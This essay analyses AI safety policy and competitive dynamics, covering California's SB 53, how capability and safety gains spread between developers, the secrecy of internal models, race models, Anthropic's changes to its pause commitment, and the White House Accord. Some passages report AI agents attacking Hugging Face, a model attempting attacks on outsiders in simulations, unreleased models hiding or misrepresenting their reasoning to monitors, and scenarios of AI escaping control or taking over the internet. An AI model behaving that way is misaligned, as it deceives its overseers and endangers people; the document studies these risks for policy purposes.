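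California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some safety practices compulsory. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, including how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

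The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI told the institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, so on this point the law requires more than the company had committed to voluntarily.

But SB 53 cannot make companies equally careful, because each company writes its own framework and a vague one is easier to follow than a strict one. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. A model deceiving its developer can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

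The law also doesn't cover every developer. Its main requirement, to publish a framework, applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Zhipu released one of the world's best open-weight models but earned $105 million in 2025, so it is too small for the requirement to apply.

### Comparing the two speeds

Safety commitments reached Anthropic's closest rivals about as fast as capabilities usually do. OpenAI's safety policy came three months after Anthropic's, which is about the capability lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model in December 2026. DeepSeek was much slower. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 model was about eight months behind the US frontier in capability (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). DeepSeek's safety policy came more than three years after Anthropic's,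 and 22 months after DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in the wider economy. More organisations are adopting policies on the responsible use of AI, but progress is uneven and slower than the deployment of AI.

These dates show that a developer can have very capable models long before it makes any public commitment about them. They don't show that DeepSeek's safety is three years behind, because it may have taken precautions before it wrote them down. A company also has less need of a policy while its models are too weak to do serious damage, but this no longer applies to the leading Chinese developers, now that GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox.

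The share of a safety gain that rivals copy, dS, also cannot be determined from the dates. In the three-developer example, dS had to reach 30% to offset full copying of A's capability gain. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories, or 60%, had published policies by the end of 2025, but dS could be far below 60% because a policy adds nothing to total safety unless it changes how a company builds or releases its models.

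A fairer comparison would measure safety the way Raschka measures capability. Researchers could take a follower's score on a test of resistance to hijacking, for instance, and find when a leading model first reached that score. This would work only for tests on which the leaders steadily improve, and on some tests they have not. In the simulations for UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted attacks on outsiders far more often than the company's older Opus 4.8, so a follower could match the newer model by becoming less safe.

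## What happens when a developer keeps its capability gains private

If capabilities spread more easily than safety practices, a careful developer might protect the frontier-wide ratio by keeping its capability gains private. Rivals can't read an unpublished paper or distil a model they can't use, so secrecy should bring dC, the share of a capability gain that rivals copy, close to zero. Suppose rivals also don't react to the gain, and the developer's own ratio is already at or above the frontier-wide ratio. The earlier proof showed that a private gain that improves the developer's ratio then cannot lower the frontier-wide ratio.

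Secrecy also gives the developer of a dangerous new model time to find out what the model does, build safeguards and warn the people whose systems are at risk. If the developer released the model straight away, attackers could start work on the same day as defenders.

Companies keep gains private to different degrees. A company may sell a model without explaining how it was made, but rivals can still distill it. It may let only chosen customers use the model, which makes distillation much harder but still shows rivals that the capability is possible. Or it may keep the model's existence secret, so outsiders can't check how the company uses it.

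### How the frontier-wide ratio can still fall

In the three-developer example, A's private gain raised the frontier-wide ratio from 0.267 to 0.281 (9/32). That improvement can disappear even if A keeps the gain completely private.

Rivals may respond to a lead that they only suspect. Employees talk, large chip orders attract attention, and companies like to show investors what they have achieved. B and C might overestimate A's lead because they can't see the model. Even a modest reaction from them would cancel A's contribution.

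B and C may also make the same advance on their own. If they reach A's new level six months later and add no safety, the ratio falls to 9/36, or 0.250, and A's secrecy will only have delayed the fall.

A can also use the private model to build its next one. If the successor has 2 more units of capability and A adds no more safety, A's own ratio drops from 0.417 to 0.357. The frontier-wide ratio drops to 9/34, or 0.265, slightly below where it started, even though the rivals have done nothing. Someone who knew about A's safety work but counted only released models would credit A with 10 units of capability and calculate 9/30, or 0.300, which would look like an improvement. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period addresses this problem by delaying the extra capability, but it doesn't limit it.

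Finally, A may keep its safety findings private along with the capability. If B and C could each use half of A's safety gain without learning the capability method, the ratio would be 10/32, or 0.313, instead of 0.281. But A may hesitate to publish, since a paper on how a secret model evades its monitors would reveal something about the model. Some safety gains also depend on the capability. A review system that works because the model reasons unusually well would be much less useful to a rival without that model.

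### Whether hidden progress makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh studied when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. Each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is its starting level plus everything it has added since. The danger depends on how far the leader is above a shared safety threshold. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a racing company's capability grows faster than the threshold. A company's profit grows by a factor of e^α with each extra unit of its own capability and shrinks by a factor of e^β with each extra unit of its rival's, where β is smaller than α.

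The result depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much to a company as it is under the model's changing rate. There are three possibilities:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small to hold the companies back. Either company would do better by racing than by joining in permanent restraint, whatever its rival did.
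- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the companies may race or hold back. Each slows down if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, the companies can sustain restraint but not an all-out race, because a company would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle range. If the companies start level at the safety threshold, keeping pace with safety is worth 0.400 to each, and racing is worth 0.345. But a company slightly ahead gets only 0.340 if it slows down until its rival, which keeps racing, catches up. Both companies would prefer joint restraint, yet neither can get it just by slowing down first.

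So far, each company can see the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that every new model stays internal for a fixed time before its developer deploys it, and that the rival can't see it until then. This makes cheating more attractive, because a company can race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the company has a lead that the rival can't close.

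Suppose the hazard in their formula is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same. If the lag is a quarter of a time unit, secret racing is worth 0.377, less than the 0.400 from restraint. If the lag is a full unit, secret racing is worth 0.410, and restraint breaks down. At this hazard, restraint holds only for lags up to about 0.61 units. Restraint fails however short the lag is when the hazard is below the lower limit, and holds for any lag when the hazard is above the upper limit.

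Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. The evaluator could report how capable a model is without explaining how the company trained it, so this need not increase diffusion. Revealing progress does not guarantee restraint, because racing together remains an equilibrium whatever the lag. It could also backfire if Emery-Xu, Park and Trager are right that competitors cut corners when they learn that they are nearly level.

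In this version of the model, a hidden capability brings neither profit nor danger until the company deploys it. The assumption about danger is false for current AI, since the main AI system in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. If hidden capability were dangerous immediately, a company that raced in secret would risk disaster before it earned anything, which should make restraint easier to sustain. But hidden capability can also benefit its developer before deployment by speeding up research, which should make restraint harder. The model cannot show which effect is larger. Either way, secret racing endangers other people sooner than it does in the model.

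### The first Claude

Anthropic's decision not to release its first Claude model in 2022 is the closest recent case to a purely private gain. The company had the model by the spring, several months before ChatGPT appeared. It gave some outside safety researchers access that year, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even when it did not publish the methods behind them. Keeping methods private limits their spread, but a demonstration can still prompt competitors to respond.

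There is no sign that rivals sped up because of the unreleased Claude. If Anthropic had released it that spring and the public had reacted as it later did to ChatGPT, the race between the largest companies might have started about half a year earlier. That is far from certain, because Anthropic was a young company with little public profile. Withholding Claude could not have delayed the race much longer anyway, since OpenAI was building a similar product and chose its own release date.

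Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude by March 2023, and says it waited until the best public models had come closer to Claude's level. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter objected that Claude still seemed to be ahead of those models when it came out. The commenter feared that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that seemed most concerned about safety, were speeding each other up. Anthropic's account is compatible with this objection, because Claude could still have been ahead after the gap narrowed. The delay may have kept Anthropic from starting the race, but the release still added a strong competitor to it.

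### The delay of Mythos

Constantin reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, after building stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that about 50 partners received access that month. On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

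Some of Anthropic's competitors had access to the model despite the restriction. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all build AI models, among the launch partners, and Google Cloud offered the model to selected customers. The three companies had access for defensive work, and nothing suggests that they used it to improve their own models. But even a careful restricted release can give competitors an early look at a new capability.

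OpenAI caught up in hacking ability within weeks of the announcement. At the end of April, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. On the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged a slightly higher pass rate, 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected.

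Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. It also cited an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that could do as well with more guidance from its user. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI began offering vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.5.

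OpenAI almost certainly did not need to copy Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos only about three weeks before the GPT-5.5 test results, so OpenAI must have done most of its work on GPT-5.5 by then. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. A company that makes its models better at ordinary software work may therefore make them better at hacking without trying to. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than that trend predicted.

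The delay still had a benefit. By early June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Repairing these flaws protects people from attackers using any company's model, so the safety gain did not depend on rivals doing the same. But Anthropic said the main bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them, and finding a flaw does not protect defenders until someone repairs it.

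Anthropic's account of its safeguards is somewhat puzzling. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards in the weeks before the launch. So the safeguards existed in some form on 2 June, and Anthropic may have meant only that it had not finished testing them.

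General access lasted three days. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the hacking ability in question was already widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument also applies to its own delay, because keeping one model private protects people much less once competitors sell something similar. Anthropic later restored access. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still limited the least restricted version to vetted organisations.

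### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not explain how they had found them. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

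This secrecy is selective. People can protect themselves by moving to the newer standards without knowing how the attacks work. In terms of the diffusion condition, the companies tried to spread the safety gain while withholding the capability gain. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and began strengthening the safeguards meant to stop those models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

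Attackers can learn from the warning that there is something to find. The warning is probably still justified, because two companies had already found such weaknesses independently and others may follow. According to the joint statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, so the details must stay secret for months to protect even them, and longer to protect slower organisations.

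A partial disclosure can also confuse the people it should help. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently conflicting warnings before the joint statement. On 30 November, Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on standards built for the quantum era, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. On the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

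The companies have not published exactly when they made their discoveries. The time between the two discoveries would show how soon one frontier developer reached a result that another was keeping private, which would be valuable evidence about secrecy in general. The dates would also show how long each company waited before telling the government. The companies may have a good security reason to withhold them, but outsiders cannot check whether the companies told the government "promptly."

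### Stronger models inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The Axios report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors.

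The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no measurements, so it can't show how large the gap between private and public models is. But there is public evidence that a gap exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical proofs. Publishing such results also gives rivals a reason to hurry, even though they can't use the models behind them.

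People at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company could then sell scientific or business products that rely on the model without giving customers unrestricted access to it. This would reduce misuse and make distillation harder, but it would not stop the company's staff from using the model to build a stronger one or prevent the model from escaping control during a test. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

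OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the problem more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company accepted responsibility for how it trains and uses its models as well as for what it releases. It said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the pretraining of one recent model to improve security. Slower releases alone would do little for the frontier-wide ratio if internal development continued at the same speed.

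### When secrecy protects the ratio

How much keeping a gain private helps depends on how long it stays private and what the developer does in the meantime. Suppose again that B and C eventually make A's advance themselves, adding 4 units of capability between them and no safety. Total capability will then be 36, so total safety must reach 9.6 to keep the frontier-wide ratio at its original 0.267. Total safety is 9 after A's private gain, which leaves a shortfall of 0.6. If A adds half a unit of safety a month, it must keep the gain private for a little over five weeks to make up the difference before B and C catch up.

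If A also uses the private model to add 4 units to its own capability, total capability will be 40. Total safety must then reach 10.67, so A needs more than three months. A could shorten that time by sharing safety findings its rivals would use, or by helping others fix the weaknesses its model finds.

Secrecy works best for a gain that rivals would otherwise have copied and could not soon discover themselves. It also works better if the developer can share the protection without the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI tried to do with cryptography. If rivals are already close to the same advance, as OpenAI was in the spring of 2026, secrecy gives defenders little more than a short head start.

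Secrecy hides a fall in the ratio only when the developer's internal capability grows faster than its safety work can justify. Meanwhile, its public models may look increasingly well protected, because the developer is improving their safeguards while keeping its strongest models private. To tell whether this is happening, an outside evaluator would need to know how capable the internal models are, how well the developer can control them, and how much research they do on their successors.

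## What one developer's restraint achieves without a common rule

A careful developer can make fewer capability gains instead of hiding them. If it keeps up its safety work, its own ratio will rise. The effect on the frontier depends on how much of the total danger that developer caused and on whether its rivals slow down too. Gan's model of a race between three companies gives figures for both and compares them with those for a common rule, a limit that binds every frontier developer at once.

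### Why the companies hurry

The model covers a period of very rapid progress, from when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, a company puts 50% into capability research, 5% into safety and the rest into serving customers, and the period lasts 18 months. Each company chooses its own capability share, but Gan holds the safety share at 5%.

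A company that halves its capability share to 25% takes only four months longer, 22 instead of 18. The delay is small partly because a company's computing power doubles every six months, so a slower company has more of it by the time it reaches each level. Extra computing power also has diminishing returns, since quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research.

A powerful model is dangerous for as long as the company uses it, and training a stronger one adds danger because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety research reduces both dangers. A year of it at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later capability level by nearly two thirds. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each new level, but it also prolongs everyone's exposure to the existing models. In Gan's scenario, the extra learning reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure adds. If the companies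 learned nothing about safety in the meantime, slowing down would increase the danger.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39. The model's central quantity is the hurdle, the reduction in H a company requires before it will accept one more month of delay.

If the companies decided together, their only reason to hurry would be that they prefer to earn money sooner. Gan sets this preference at 0.25% a month, so they would accept any month of delay that lowered H by at least 0.0025. A company deciding alone would require three times that reduction, or 0.0075, because a catastrophe at any company would destroy what all three stand to gain, but each company counts only its own loss.

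The prize for leading the market raises the hurdle much further. Every company that gets through the period has a valuable business, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much as each of those businesses. Arriving a year earlier than a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5. One company's better odds are another's worse odds, so the prize gives the group no reason to hurry, but it gives each member a strong one. The full hurdle is:

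Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies could win. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 8.25% a month, 33 times the hurdle for a joint decision.

The two reasons for haste reinforce each other. If the companies ignored each other's losses but had no prize to compete for, they would put 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If they competed for the prize but each counted all the danger it created, the figures would be 3.1% and 33%. With both reasons present, the companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

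### One company slows down

The best common rule would have each of the three companies put 0.06% of its computing power into capability research. The period would then last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. The table compares one company acting alone with all three adopting the same share. The arrival times in the middle rows follow from Gan's formula.

| Restrained company's capability share | When it finishes | Rivals' capability share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if all three do the same |
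|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 18 months | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 28 months | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 33 months | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A company that almost stops its capability research on its own achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Most of this reduction comes from the company itself creating much less danger. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response accounts for only about 4 percentage points of the 18-point reduction.

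The rivals slow down because, with one competitor unlikely to win, each already has nearly an even chance of the prize, and a further head start increases its expected winnings by a smaller proportion. But cutting their share from 50% to 35% delays them by only about two months. They finish after about 20 months, four years before the restrained company.

The result depends heavily on each company creating a third of the danger. If the frontier had ten equally dangerous companies and one stopped, the cumulative hazard would fall by only about a tenth, ignoring any response by the others.

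A fairly weak common rule does better than extreme restraint by one company. If the rule could delay the companies by no more than 12 months, the best version would set the share at 7.7% and lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%. But a voluntary promise by all three to keep the slow pace would not hold. At that pace, another month of delay lowers H by only 0.0025, so any company that could break the promise would gain by speeding up.

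### How far the figures depend on the scenario

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set κ so that the racing companies would choose a 50% share, so the model cannot show that real companies would race that hard.

Gan gives a second version in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the figure another group of forecasters gave for AI escaping human control and taking over by 2100. AI researchers' median answers in surveys are lower still, at 5% to 10%. In the 25% version, the common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, and a racing company's hurdle is about 7 times the joint one instead of 33 times. Competition for the prize explains 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule instead of 65%, averaged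 over the two orders in which one can remove the causes.

Acting alone still achieves much less than a common rule when the danger is lower. If one company adopted the common rule's pace in the 25% version and its rivals did not react, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 18.5%. That reduction is a little under a third of what the common rule achieves. At full-speed risks below about 12%, the model can't reproduce a race at a 50% share, because the companies would choose to go faster than that.

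The model has other limits. Each company picks one share for the whole period and can't change it after seeing who is ahead. The model also ignores income from customers during the race. Most importantly for judging restraint, rivals respond only to their changed chance of winning. The model leaves out the possibility that one company's example could persuade rivals that slowing down is sensible, or help a government pass a law. A defender of unilateral restraint might expect most of its benefit to come from those effects.

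### If every company published its findings

In Gan's model, the companies would also slow to the common rule's pace without any rule if each immediately published all its capability findings, because none could then get ahead. Removing the prize for getting ahead while findings stayed private would leave the capability share at 0.33%. Universal publication would bring it down to 0.06%, because each company would also take into account all the danger its research added.

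Companies publish late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. Even Moonshot, which gives away its models' weights, sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before releasing its weights.

A single company can't produce the effect if it is the only one publishing. Its rivals could add its findings to their own private ones and keep competing for the prize, as in the diffusion example. Publishing only safety findings could help in other ways, but it would not remove the incentive to compete, because companies would still have their private capability gains. Those gains also make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

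### How people respond to a competitor's caution

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment offers some evidence on how people react to a cautious rival. Pairs of players raced each other, choosing between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the game's currency, but each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback that could wipe out the winner's entire payoff.

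The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. In the analysis that simply added the factors together, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* found a less consistent effect than its title suggests. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of making an unsafe choice by about a third. When both had just chosen unsafe development, the player in front was estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again. In the simpler analysis, which did not separate these cases, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything.

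The results are mildly encouraging for a company thinking of slowing down, because players were more careful after their opponent made a careful move. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this is an association and doesn't establish that one safe choice causes another, since a player's last move depends on everything that happened before it. In a simplified model they built to interpret the results, starting safely and then copying the opponent was the best strategy only when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%.

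The experiment also made mutual caution unattractive, because each player earned 2 units in a round when both chose unsafe development and only 1 when both chose safe development. Real AI companies, by contrast, might all prefer to slow down together.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Companies can also write their response to a careless rival into their safety policies. In October 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, analysed such clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues). It found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all referred to competitors' models in some way when assessing risk.

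OpenAI's policy allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy allowed a similar reduction on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small, and Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it made such a reduction. The other companies' clauses were vaguer. Meta, for example, asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model from a competitor could make Meta's count as less of a problem.

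The reasoning is sound in some cases. If criminals can already get the same help from a model without safeguards, strict safeguards on another model may impose a large burden and protect few people. The company is in effect judging its safeguards by how much they change the total danger across all developers, which is also the measure used in the frontier-wide standard.

Williams and colleagues explain why a company often misjudges a competitor's model and its safeguards. The company rarely knows exactly how capable the model is and may not see all the safeguards. Commercial pressure also encourages it to judge those safeguards too harshly.

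Even with perfect information, one developer's restraint leaves the total risk unchanged only under demanding conditions. The risk of misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the unprotected model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing by using two models together. Accidents such as bad medical advice become more common as more people use poorly protected models. For loss of control, a second model with a 1% chance of escaping roughly doubles the danger, whatever the first company does.

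Small increases in risk can also add up. If five companies each add half a percentage point to the total risk, the total rises by about two and a half points, though each company can truthfully call its own share small. DeepSeek's later policy has the same weakness. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the careless developer keeps it from becoming the worst, but the worst developer still sets the level that OpenAI has to beat.

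### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy came to depend, in stages, on what its competitors did. Williams and colleagues note that the first version, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, the company could loosen them if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, the third version dropped the commitment to pause alone if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough.

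Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. The careful developers would lose their ability to do useful safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

Gan's figures don't support the last step of Anthropic's argument, since one company's near-stop lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. But they don't refute it either, because Gan assumes that all companies are equally dangerous at a given pace and that their safety research doesn't help one another. Anthropic's argument is about what happens when a careful company gives way to less careful ones.

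Replying to StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the commenter RogerDearnaley gives a simple version of the argument against stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly and only a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. This holds if only the winner can cause the catastrophe. If every developer can, stopping alone improves the odds. With Anthropic at 80% and two rivals at 60% each, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 29%, and it rises to 36% if Anthropic withdraws.

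A company could avoid much of this dilemma by promising to pause if named competitors also do. The company gives up little unless the others accept, and their responses show whether they are willing to pause. But competitors that negotiated the terms would face legal risk under antitrust law, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

### Amodei's plan and the embedded evaluators

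Amodei proposed a way towards shared limits in September 2026. His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

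Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. He said AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He now believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

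Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and by November the evaluators had started work. Their presence could let competitors trust one another's promises, though it doesn't slow anything down by itself.

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators will work without government power. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but those supervisors are required by law and backed by the threat of heavy fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the staff around them, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the industry's funders pay them well, their independence is doubtful. Amodei's November proposal to require embedded evaluators by law answers Karpf's first objection but not the one about pay.

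### The delayed training run

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic said it would wait longer if necessary. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei gives the dates as November to January and calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

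This is a small step by the standard of Gan's model, in which a company that cuts its capability share to 10% finishes ten months late and the chance of catastrophe falls by only 7 percentage points. The delay may also slow capability less than its length suggests. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Those stages matter a great deal, as Anthropic's Sonnet models showed. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up without knowing how it used the computing power. But the security work has some value even if capability research never slowed, since anyone who stole the weights would get the whole gain.

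### OpenAI publishes its perplexity losses

Pachocki wrote in November that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. But he thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify doing so. Don't Worry About the Vase agrees that the disclosure put OpenAI at a real disadvantage, and quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking the company for sharing more than Anthropic had.

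The figures give log-perplexity, a form of the same score in which lower is still better, for 13 models on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

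A common limit on perplexity would slow only part of AI progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity but different release dates. Their capability rose 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, partly because companies under such a limit would put much more effort into improving their models in other ways.

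The figures OpenAI published make a limit easier to negotiate, because governments and competitors can see how fast the company was moving before any limit applied. OpenAI has not accepted any limit by publishing them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as Gan describes it, each company is to have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

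The accord is closer to a common rule than any one company's policy, because six companies made the same commitments. But it is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so in Gan's model it would leave the companies' reasons for racing unchanged.

The audits could still make the race less dangerous by increasing safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would also respond to the lower danger by raising their capability share from 50% to 75%, the most the extra safety work leaves room for. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. The model does not measure how well the audits would work.

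The accord allows its commitments to become law later, but each company would still be free to choose its speed. Amodei's proposed legislation goes further because it includes speed limits. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. This partly answers critics who said Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override parts of state law.

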